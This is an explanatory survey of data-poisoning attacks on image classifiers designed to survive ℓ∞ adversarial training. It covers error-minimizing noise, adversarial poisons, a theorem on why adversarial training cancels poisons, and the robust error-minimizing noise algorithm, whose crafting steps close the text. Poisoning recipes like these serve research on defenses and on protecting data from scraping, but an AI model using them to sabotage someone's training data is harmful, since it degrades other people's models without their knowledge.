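# Data poisoning designed to survive ℓ∞ adversarial training

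## Adversarial training, data poisoning and the two radii

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. With image classifiers, the changes can be too small for a person to notice. An availability attack is data poisoning that aims to lower a model's overall test performance, rather than change its answers on chosen inputs. Such attacks do great damage to models trained in the ordinary way. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine of them on a ten-class benchmark. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 94% to between 10% and 24%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

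Researchers developed adversarial training to protect a trained model against people who tamper with the images it classifies. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it the form that most later work uses. Adversarial training also undoes most poisons made of small perturbations, so since 2021 researchers have asked whether an attacker who expects this defense can design a poison that survives it.

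### Standard and adversarial training

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, which makes 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. CIFAR-100 has the same format, but with 100 classes and only 500 training images in each. Some papers also use SVHN, a set of house-number digits, or the first 100 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

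Write the training set as pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an image and its label, and the classifier as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right label. Standard training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss on the images as they are:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

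A classifier trained in the standard way can be right on nearly every test image and still fail on copies that look identical. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists one such network with 94.78% clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified test images) and 0% robust accuracy (accuracy on test images that an attack has perturbed within a stated radius).

Adversarial training swaps each image for the nearby copy that the current model handles worst:

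$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_t} L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

The inner maximization attacks the model, and the outer minimization trains the model to withstand that attack. "Nearby" means inside the ℓ∞ ball, the set of all images that differ from $x_i$ by at most $\varepsilon_t$ in every pixel value. The usual radius is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so this is 8 levels on the original 0-to-255 scale, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. The other 3,071 values can all change at the same time, each independently by up to 8 levels.

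Nobody can search such a ball exhaustively, so the learner approximates the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

In the earlier example, a random starting point inside the ball might move the red value from 120 to 125. The learner holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 values. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which is positive if raising the value would raise the loss. If the sign is positive for the red value, PGD raises it by the step size $\alpha$, say 2 levels, to 127. A second step in the same direction would take it to 129, outside the ball, so the projection $\Pi$ returns it to 128. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8. After the last step,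 the learner updates $\theta$ on the perturbed images and discards the perturbations. When the same image next comes up, the search starts again on a model that has changed since.

PGD can also minimize the loss if the sign of its step is reversed. This produces a "helpful" perturbation, which makes the image easier to classify. Attackers who poison data use PGD both to maximize and to minimize the loss.

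There is no proof that PGD finds the true maximum. The evidence that it does comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted it from 100,000 random points around several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Measured robust accuracy still depends on the attack used. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so any such figure is best read as an upper limit.

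Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The usual test network in the poisoning literature is ResNet-18, a convolutional network of 18 layers. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images and measured a clean accuracy of 94.62% after standard training and 85.18% after adversarial training at 8/255. Zhu and colleagues got almost the same results, 94.45% and 85.10%. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, report a robust accuracy of 51.71% for a network with 85.14% clean accuracy. The drop in clean accuracy can be much larger on harder data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a larger network on ImageNet.

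Larger networks and more data have since reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The top entry on RobustBench reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, with a very large network and 300 million additional synthetic images. Poisoning experiments mostly use ResNet-18 and no extra data, so their models reach at most about 85% clean accuracy when trained adversarially at 8/255. A poison that leaves clean accuracy at 84% has therefore had almost no effect.

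### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker starts with clean, correctly labelled images and adds a small perturbation $p_i$ to each image $x_i$ without changing its label. The learner then trains on the perturbed images, and the trained model is tested on clean ones. The attacker cannot access the training code or control how the learner trains. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) points out that whoever releases the perturbed data cannot modify it afterwards. The poison therefore stays fixed while the learner's own perturbations adapt throughout training.

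This kind of poison is hard to clean up because the labels are correct, so an expert who checks every label will find nothing to fix. Filtering does not help much either, because the attacker has usually perturbed the entire training set, so a filter that caught every poisoned image would leave nothing to train on.

Assuming that an attacker can perturb every training image is generous to the attacker. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, defend the assumption with the example of an organisation that releases internal data for peer assessment but does not want competitors to train a good robust model on it. They add that the assumption gives a worst case, which is useful for theory. In practice, a learner may well have clean images from elsewhere, which dilute the poison. When Tao and colleagues added clean SVHN images to poisoned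 ones in the 2021 paper, accuracy under standard training rose with the number of clean images added.

People might poison training data either to sabotage someone else's model or to make their own images useless to anyone who scrapes them from the web for training. Zhu and colleagues cite a press report that one company collected more than three billion facial images to build a commercial recognition system. Images that their owners perturb to prevent such use are called unlearnable examples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, consider them close to availability poisoning and see intent as the main difference, since unlearnable examples are meant to protect data rather than sabotage a model.

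Fu and colleagues call the data owner a "defender", but "attacker" more commonly means whoever perturbs the images, whatever the motive. The motive does affect what counts as success. A saboteur may be content with lowering the accuracy of a rival's model by ten points, but that is a poor result for a data owner, because a model with 75% accuracy on ten classes has still learned a great deal from the images.

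### Two nested problems, then three

If the learner uses standard training, the attacker faces a bilevel problem, an optimization with another optimization inside it:

$$\max_{\|p_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_{\theta^*}(x), y)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i} L(f_\theta(x_i+p_i), y_i)$$

The outer line is the attacker's goal, a high loss on clean images, and the inner line is the learner's training on the poisoned images. To measure exactly how well a poison works, the attacker would have to train a whole network on it, and train another after every adjustment.

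Adversarial training puts a third problem inside the second:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_t} L(f_\theta(x_i+p_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

Under adversarial training, the poison $p_i$ must still work after the learner adds the most damaging $\delta_i$ to it. With seven PGD steps, each update of the learner's parameters also takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in standard training.

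Attackers avoid solving the nested problem directly by using a crafting model, a model of their own that stands in for the learner's. In the simplest version, they train it once, freeze it, and use PGD to compute a perturbation for each image that raises or lowers the frozen model's loss. This replaces the nested problem with 50,000 small, separate ones, but it works only if the poison carries over to a network the attacker has never seen. The poison does carry over when the learner uses standard training. Tao and colleagues found that an earlier attack that tackled the bilevel problem more directly took about 7,400 minutes, or five days, on CIFAR-10. Their own attacks with a frozen crafting model took 30 to 39 minutes, and most did comparable damage. A frozen crafting model trained in the standard way is a much worse stand-in when the learner uses adversarial training, and the designers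 of adaptive poisons (poisons made with adversarial training in mind) have put much of their effort into finding a better one.

### Three aims

The objective above has the attacker lower clean accuracy. An attacker may instead go after robust accuracy, by making the loss high on perturbed test images:

$$\max_{\|p_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

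Here $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the attack at test time. This aim makes sense only against adversarial training, because a model trained in the standard way has practically no robust accuracy to lose. Tao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, treat it as a separate threat from the attack on clean accuracy. The worst-case loss in a ball is never smaller than the loss at its centre, so a poison that pushes clean accuracy down to 50% also caps robust accuracy at 50%. But a model can lose its robustness and still classify clean images as well as ever, so a learner who checks only clean accuracy will not notice.

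The remaining aim is to make the model misclassify chosen inputs but otherwise behave normally, usually by altering only a small part of the training data. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to control the model's answer on a particular test image. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who do this by imperceptibly modifying a small fraction of the training images. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger, which *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) describes as a specific patch, and the model misclassifies images that carry it. Average accuracy does not measure the success of either attack.

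### The poison radius and the training radius

Two radii have now appeared, and they belong to different people. The poison radius $\varepsilon_p$ is the largest change the attacker makes to any pixel value of a training image. The training radius $\varepsilon_t$ is the distance within which the learner perturbs images during adversarial training. (The notation is that of Wang and colleagues; other papers use other letters.)

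Much of what follows depends on the ratio of the two radii. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 and an attacker with a poison radius of 8 levels moves it to 128. A learner with a training radius of 8 searches from 120 to 136, which includes the original value, but a learner with a training radius of 4 searches only from 124 to 132, which does not. The same reasoning applies to all 3,072 values in the image, so whenever the training radius $\varepsilon_t$ is at least as large as the poison radius $\varepsilon_p$, the clean image lies in the ball the learner trains on. Tao and colleagues based a theorem about why adversarial training removes poisons on this fact.

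Clean accuracy depends strongly on the ratio of the training radius to the poison radius. Zhu and colleagues tested error-minimizing noise with a poison radius of 8/255. This poison makes the training loss very small, so the model learns little besides the noise. Clean accuracy was 24% under standard training, 53% with a training radius of 2/255 and 84% with 4/255.

A cautious learner might conclude that the training radius should simply be large. But the learner often does not know the poison radius, and every increase costs accuracy even if the data turn out to be clean. In the same experiments, clean images gave these results:

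| Training radius | Clean accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.45% |
| 2/255 | 91.95% |
| 4/255 | 89.77% |
| 6/255 | 87.54% |
| 8/255 | 85.10% |

The attacker's radius has a different limit, since a large perturbation becomes visible. Most papers set $\varepsilon_p$ to 8/255. Wang and colleagues went up to 32/255, which allows the red value of 120 to become anything from 88 to 152. An attack's main result is hard to interpret unless both radii are given.

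### Robust and non-robust features

Why do small perturbations have such power over a classifier in the first place? The explanation that most poisoning papers rely on comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image into a number, and work with two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot g(x)] > 0$. It is robust if the correlation stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

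$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y \cdot g(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The shape of a cat's ears is probably robust, because changing each pixel value by 8 levels does not turn pointed ears into floppy ones. A faint pattern in the fur, which shifts pixel values by only a level or two, may also occur more often in cats than in dogs. This pattern also helps a classifier tell them apart, but the same 8-level change can erase it or replace it with a pattern more common in dogs.

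A toy model, which Tao and colleagues (2022) took largely from earlier work by Tsipras and others, illustrates this numerically. Each example has one strong feature with mean $y$ and many weak ones with mean $0.01y$, all with random noise of standard deviation 1. With 30,000 weak features, the best standard classifier adds up all the features, each weighted by its mean, and is right about 98% of the time. If an adversary shifts every feature by 0.02 against the label, the strong feature's mean falls only from 1 to 0.98, but each weak feature now points to the wrong class, and accuracy falls to about 16%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores about 84% both before and after the shift, but its clean accuracy is 14 points lower than the standard classifier's. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this tradeoff between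 robustness and clean accuracy can exist even in a simple setting.

For real images, the best evidence is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked another class as a target, perturbed the image slightly until a standard model classified it as the target, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a network trained on it reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test set when targets were random, and 43.7% when every class had a fixed target. The lower result is stronger evidence because with random targets the perturbations can add a little robust information about the new label, whereas with fixed targets the visible shapes consistently indicate the wrong class and can only lower accuracy.

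Some researchers question parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural ones are, because a model should then be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't directly use such features and instead exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for. The poisoning argument needs only the weaker claim that standard models rely on brittle patterns and adversarially trained ones mostly do not. Wang and colleagues conclude that a poison computed on a standard crafting model consists of non-robust features, which adversarial training discards.

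## Why adversarial training removes ordinary poisons

Most researchers who design poisons assume that the learner will use standard training. They usually compare their results with two attacks from 2021: error-minimizing noise, which makes training images too easy to classify, and adversarial poisons, which add features of a wrong class to the images. Either attack cuts the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier to 20% or less, but adversarial training restores nearly all of the lost accuracy.

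### Error-minimizing noise

A network learns from its errors. When it already gives an image's label a probability close to 1, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, and training on that image hardly changes the parameters. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, used this fact to make images from which a network would gain almost nothing. Their noise comes from a problem with two minimizations:

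$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|p_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} L(f_\theta(x_i+p_i), y_i)$$

The noise and the crafting model's parameters are both optimized to lower the same loss. If the attacker fully trained the crafting model, it would classify the images from their content, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the model undertrained. On CIFAR-10 they update its parameters ten times, then hold them fixed and run 20 PGD steps on every training image, with the sign reversed to lower the loss, moving each pixel value by 0.8 levels per step. They repeat this cycle until the model misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. The procedure takes about 60% as long as training a model normally.

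With a poison radius of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 19.93% clean accuracy, compared with 94.77% on the original images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 70.96% to 14.81%. Huang and colleagues computed the noise with a ResNet-18, but it also worked on three other networks. A simpler version, which adds the same pattern to every image of a class, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 16.42%. However, shared patterns are easier to detect. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) point out in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* that anyone can recover such a pattern by averaging the images of a class.

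Networks trained on these images learn mostly the noise, so the idea that there is "nothing to learn" from them explains only part of the effect. A new network starts with random parameters, and the noise was not computed for those parameters, so the network's loss on the poisoned images starts high and it has to learn something to lower it. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, trained networks on several poisons and then added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. The networks trained on error-minimizing noise often predicted the label of the training image the noise came from, regardless of what the test image showed.

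The pictures under the noise add very little to accuracy. Huang and colleagues poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10. A network trained on only the clean 20% reached 84.30% accuracy, and adding the 40,000 poisoned images raised this only to 86.85%.

### Adversarial poisons

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* describes an attack that works in the opposite direction. The attacker runs 250 PGD steps on each image to raise the loss of a frozen crafting model trained on clean images. In a class-targeted version, the attacker instead lowers the loss for one wrong label per class, so every dog image might move toward "cat". The images keep their correct labels in both versions.

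Huang and colleagues had already tried noise of this kind, using only 20 PGD steps, and found that networks still learned from the images. Liu and colleagues attribute the later success to using more steps. With 250 steps, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 94.56% to 6.25%. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the untargeted version lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and the class-targeted version lowered it to 1.45%.

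An accuracy of 6.25% is below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the network must have learned something systematically wrong. It classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals. For example, if an attacker using the class-targeted version adds a faint cat pattern to every dog image, the network learns that this pattern means "dog". Clean cat images contain the pattern naturally, so the network classifies them as dogs.

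A relabelling experiment like that of Ilyas and colleagues supports this explanation. When the researchers gave each poisoned image the wrong label that the crafting model assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the perturbations contain useful features of other classes. A learner can't use relabelling as a defense because it requires the crafting model, and anyone able to train that model already has the clean data.

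### How the learner's perturbations cancel the poison

The learner perturbs training inputs to raise the loss. If the model has come to rely on the poison, removing the poison is an effective way to raise the loss.

A linear model makes the arithmetic easy to see. Suppose it scores an image by a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights $w$, and a higher score means more confidence in the right label. The noise $p$ adds $w \cdot p$ to the score. The most it can add is $\varepsilon_p\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it reaches this maximum only if it moves every pixel value the full distance in the direction that its weight favours. The learner can move every pixel value by $\varepsilon_t$ in the opposite direction, which subtracts $\varepsilon_t\|w\|_1$. The noise and the learner's perturbation together therefore add at most

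$$(\varepsilon_p - \varepsilon_t)\,\|w\|_1$$

When the poison and adversarial training use the same ℓ∞ radius, the training perturbation can cancel the poison's noise completely. The model therefore gains nothing from detecting the noise and can lower its worst-case loss only by using the original image.

The cancellation also works on adversarial poisons. Suppose the attacker adds a cat pattern to every dog and a ship pattern to every cat. Under standard training, the model can learn that the cat pattern means "dog". Under adversarial training with equal radii, each clean cat, with its natural cat pattern, lies in the ball around its own poisoned copy. That copy is labeled "cat", so a model that classifies cat patterns as dogs has a high loss on every cat in the training set. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* reports a clean accuracy of 83.01% after adversarial training on class-targeted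 poisons, averaged over five runs. No other defense tested in the paper exceeded 25%.

### The theorem of Tao and colleagues

Real networks aren't linear, but the theorem that Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 covers them too. Call the average loss on clean data the natural risk, and the average worst-case loss within the training radius the adversarial risk. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of clean images with their labels, and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ the distribution after poisoning. For any classifier $f$ and any data distribution, if $\varepsilon_p \le \varepsilon_t$, then

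$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, \mathcal{D}) \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat{\mathcal{D}})$$

To prove this, take a clean image $x$ with label $y$ and its poisoned copy $x' = x + p$. The learner may add any $\delta$ of size up to $\varepsilon_t$ to the copy. One permitted choice is $\delta = -p$, because $p$ is no larger than $\varepsilon_p$, and this choice turns $x'$ back into $x$. The highest loss in the ball must be at least as high as the loss on $x$:

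$$L(f(x), y) \;=\; L(f(x' - p), y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_t} L(f(x'+\delta), y)$$

Averaging both sides over all images gives the theorem.

Tao and colleagues prove this result using the ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the smallest radius r such that moving each example by at most r, without changing its label, can turn one distribution into the other. This distance is the same in both directions, so if the poisoned distribution lies within a given radius of the clean one, the clean one also lies within that radius of the poisoned one.

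Adversarial training on poisoned data therefore minimizes an upper bound on the clean-data loss. If the loss counts errors, a model that classifies 70% of poisoned images correctly under every permitted perturbation must also classify at least 70% of the clean images correctly. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker found the poison, so the bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. If the training radius is larger than the poison radius, the bound still holds but is looser.

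### Tests on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues tested six poisons with both radii at 8/255. They computed four with a frozen standard model. The fifth uses a random pattern for each class and needs no model. The sixth is the older attack that took five days to compute because the attacker trains a separate network to generate the noise. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 after three kinds of training. In the middle column, the learner adds random noise within the same radius instead of searching for the worst-case perturbation.

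| Poison | Standard training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Moves each image toward another class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Moves each image further into its own class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, pointing to another class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, pointing to its own class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
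| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |
| Noise from a trained generator | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |

The most damaging poison cut the accuracy of standard training from 94.62% to 9.40%, while adversarial training on the same data reached 86.37%, slightly higher than the 85.18% it reached on clean data. These are single runs, so a difference of about one point may be chance. There is also reason to expect a small gain from the poison that moves each image further into its own class, because it strengthens weak features that help on clean images. Tao and colleagues proved, in the toy model of strong and weak features, that an adversarially trained classifier still relies on the weak features to some extent.

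Adding random noise barely helps against most of these poisons. The noise changes each of the 3,072 pixel values independently, so the effects on the model's score largely cancel out. The learner has to search instead for the changes that increase the model's loss most.

Under standard training, the poison that moves images further into their own class leaves accuracy at 61%, compared with 20% for the noise of Huang and colleagues. Both lower the loss on the correct label, but Tao and colleagues used a frozen model that already classified clean images well, whereas Huang and colleagues kept updating an undertrained one. The experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the alternating procedure matters.

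### A newer poison with the same weakness

Liu and colleagues published a much cheaper attack in 2026, perturbation-induced linearization (PIL). Its crafting model is a linear classifier, which has a single weight for each pixel value and class. The attacker trains it on clean images and then looks for a perturbation $\delta$ for each image that minimizes

$$\lambda \, L_{\text{CE}}(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta), y) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{KL}}\!\left(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta), \tfrac{1}{k}\mathbf{1}\right)$$

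The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the linear classifier can predict the label from the perturbation alone. The second term measures how far the classifier's prediction for the altered image is from uniform over the $k$ classes, so minimizing it keeps the classifier from identifying the image's own class. Setting $\lambda = 0.9$ puts most of the weight on the first term. The attacker then subtracts $\delta$ from the image and releases the result.

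The computation took 41 seconds on CIFAR-10. Standard training on the poisoned images gave a clean accuracy of 12.77%, compared with 92.11% on the originals. But adversarial training removed most of the effect once its radius reached half the poison radius of 8/255:

| Training radius | Clean data | PIL | Error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31% | 78.15% | 87.04% |
| 4/255 | 86.41% | 83.36% | 85.91% |
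| 8/255 | 80.59% | 79.25% | 80.21% |
| 16/255 | 60.15% | 58.23% | 62.53% |

At 8/255, the poison lowered the learner's accuracy by 1.3 points. Adversarial training on clean data gave 80.59% in this experiment, below the usual 85%, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Tao and colleagues. The result for error-minimizing noise at 2/255 conflicts with the 53% that Zhu and colleagues measured.

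Liu and colleagues still count this as a practical victory for the data owner, because adversarial training takes much more computing and does not fully recover the lost accuracy. They have a point, since the learner ends up with 79% accuracy instead of the 92% that clean data would have given. However, adversarial training itself accounts for 11.5 of the 12.9 lost points, and the learner may have an alternative that takes less computing. In the same paper, standard training on images saved with very strong JPEG compression recovered 76.71% accuracy on PIL.

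### Strong signals that are easy to erase

A poison has to be a strong training signal, or the model will learn from the image's original content instead. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore signals that a small perturbation can erase, and an attacker limited to small perturbations has trouble producing any other kind.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, for example, calculate each value in an image's noise pattern as a fixed weighted sum of eight neighbouring values, with different weights for each class. This requires no crafting model or training data. The patterns look complicated but are regular enough that a three-layer network with weights set by hand can tell the classes of noise apart perfectly. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise reached only 11.75% accuracy on clean images.

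Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested adversarial training against their poison, measuring perturbations by ℓ2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The poison had a radius of 1. With a training radius of 0.125, models trained on poisoned data reached 33.22% clean accuracy, compared with 87.07% for models trained on clean data. Accuracy after poisoning rose to 57.08% at a training radius of 0.25 and to 81.27% at 0.5, the same as with clean training data. Five other poisons also lost nearly all their effect at 0.5.

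So the learner often needs a smaller training radius than the theorem requires. Tao and colleagues also found this in an ℓ2 experiment with a poison radius of 0.5. The best training radius was about 0.4 for poisons with one optimized pattern per class, 0.25 for those with a separate perturbation for each image, and only 0.1 for random patterns. The linear model may explain why. When the learner's radius is half the attacker's, the noise stays useful only if it has more than half of the largest possible effect on the score. An attacker who hasn't planned for adversarial training has no particular reason to meet that condition.

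### What the theorem leaves open

An attacker can't break the theorem, but it has limits, and the designers of adaptive poisons have looked for ways around it.

The most obvious way around the theorem is to use a poison radius larger than the training radius. The clean image may then lie outside the learner's ball, so the theorem no longer applies. But larger noise alone achieves little. Huang and colleagues enlarged their error-minimizing noise to 24/255, three times the training radius of 8/255, and the adversarially trained model still reached 79% clean accuracy. They suggested building the noise from robust features instead, which an attacker could extract from an adversarially trained model.

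A poison designed for this gap can do far more damage. Liu and colleagues also tested Fu and colleagues' robust error-minimizing noise, again with a poison radius of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 29.01% with a training radius of 2/255 and 42.84% with 4/255, both too small for the guarantee to apply. With a training radius of 8/255, equal to the poison radius, it was 82.67%, slightly higher than after training on clean data.

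An attacker can also target robust accuracy, because the theorem limits only the loss on clean images. A robust model must correctly classify every image within some test radius $\varepsilon$ of the clean one. In the earlier example of a red value moved from 120 to 128, a learner with a radius of 8 searches from 120 to 136, but a test-time attacker can lower the clean value to 112. To cover the whole test ball, the learner needs a training radius of at least $\varepsilon_p + \varepsilon$. Tao and colleagues proved in 2022 that a training radius of $2\varepsilon$ is enough when the poison and the test-time attack both have radius $\varepsilon$. But when Liu and colleagues doubled the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 on clean data, accuracy fell from 80.59% to 60.15%.

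The guarantee for clean accuracy can also be too weak to matter. The theorem bounds the clean risk by the learner's adversarial risk on the poisoned data, and this risk is high even without an attack. Adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 typically have a robust accuracy of about 50%. If a network did equally well on poisoned images, the theorem would guarantee only 50% clean accuracy, although experiments usually show about 85%. A poison could therefore lower clean accuracy by 35 points without contradicting the theorem. A poison that made the classes harder to separate would raise the adversarial risk and weaken the guarantee further.

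Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, exploit this weakness with poisons that give different classes shared features. They challenge what they describe as a consensus that poisons can hardly harm an adversarially trained model whose training radius is at least the poison radius. Even a poison designed for standard training can have some effect when the two radii are equal. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, self-ensemble protection, which computes noise from several saved stages of one model's training, reduced clean accuracy at 8/255 to 72.17%, about 8 points lower than with clean data.

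The theorem also doesn't ensure that the model will classify new images correctly. It compares averages over whole distributions, but a learner has only a finite sample, such as the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The proof does apply to each training image separately, so a low worst-case loss on the poisoned images ensures a low loss on their clean originals. This rules out the result of standard training on adversarial poisons, where the network classified nearly all the poisoned images correctly but only 6% of the originals. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defense relies on generalization, and an attacker could try to make the model fit its training images in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones.

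Finally, the learner has to train against the right kind of perturbation. The theorem holds for any distance measure, as long as the clean image is within the learner's ball under that measure. A change that looks small may still be large in ℓ∞ distance, for example if it alters a few pixels a lot.

Tao and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an existing dataset built to study shortcuts. Each image has a handwritten digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half. A zero always appears with a car, and a one always appears with a truck. Networks trained in the standard way rely only on the digit. When the researchers randomized the digits in the test images, accuracy fell to about 49%, roughly chance. With adversarial training in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, accuracy was still only 49% to 52%, presumably because such a change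 is too small to turn a zero into a one.

Tao and colleagues then changed the shape of the ball so that the learner could alter the digit's pixels over their full range but could not alter the photograph. With randomized digits, the retrained networks scored between 88.6% and 91.2%. But they had to know where the shortcut was to choose this ball, and a learner facing an unfamiliar poison usually doesn't know that.

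## Noise optimized against a simulated adversarial learner

The most direct way to design a poison for adversarial training is to simulate adversarial training while computing the poison, as Fu and colleagues did with robust error-minimizing noise (REM). They first tracked the training loss on images with Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise, and found that this noise suppressed the loss well only under standard training. Under adversarial training, the loss rose with the training radius until its curve matched the curve for clean images. They concluded that the noise should lower the adversarial training loss rather than the standard training loss.

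### The objective

REM adds a maximization inside the two minimizations of Huang and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|p_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_s} L(f_\theta(x_i+p_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters of the crafting model, and $\varepsilon_s$ is the simulated radius, the attacker's guess at the learner's training radius $\varepsilon_t$. The innermost maximization simulates the learner's search for the most damaging perturbation. The middle minimization optimizes the noise to keep the loss low despite that perturbation. The outer minimization trains the crafting model on the resulting images, so the model becomes an adversarially trained network that relies on the noise.

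The attacker wants to lower clean test accuracy, but this objective does not include it. Fu and colleagues assume that a learner that can reach a low loss by using the noise will learn little from the images themselves. This assumption also lets the attacker avoid training a full network for every candidate poison.

The poison radius must be larger than the simulated radius. Otherwise the simulated learner can cancel the noise completely, so no noise can push the loss below its value on the clean image.

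Noise can fail against adversarial training even when its radius is larger than the learner's. Ordinary error-minimizing noise with a radius of 8/255, for example, fails against a learner who trains at 4/255. The noise must also affect the model's score strongly enough to still work after the learner's perturbations partly cancel it. REM's objective requires this because weaker noise leaves a high loss, but Huang and colleagues' objective does not.

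*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves that once the poison radius exceeds a certain threshold relative to the training radius, the poisoned images can become linearly separable together with all their permitted perturbations. A learner could then fit them with a linear classifier without recognizing anything in the pictures. The theorem does not show that a deep network will use this shortcut.

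### The algorithm

For CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues use a ResNet-18 as the crafting model. Leaving out one refinement for now, they repeat these steps 5,000 times:

1. Draw 128 training images and initialize the noise for each.
2. Attack the noisy images with ten PGD steps that raise the loss, staying within the simulated radius.
3. Move the noise 1.6 levels per pixel value in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked images, then project it back into the ball of radius 8/255.
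4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. Attack the noisy images once more and update the crafting model on the result.

The attacker discards the noise after each round and keeps only the crafting model. After the last round, the attacker freezes this model, computes noise for every training image in the same way, and releases the noisy images.

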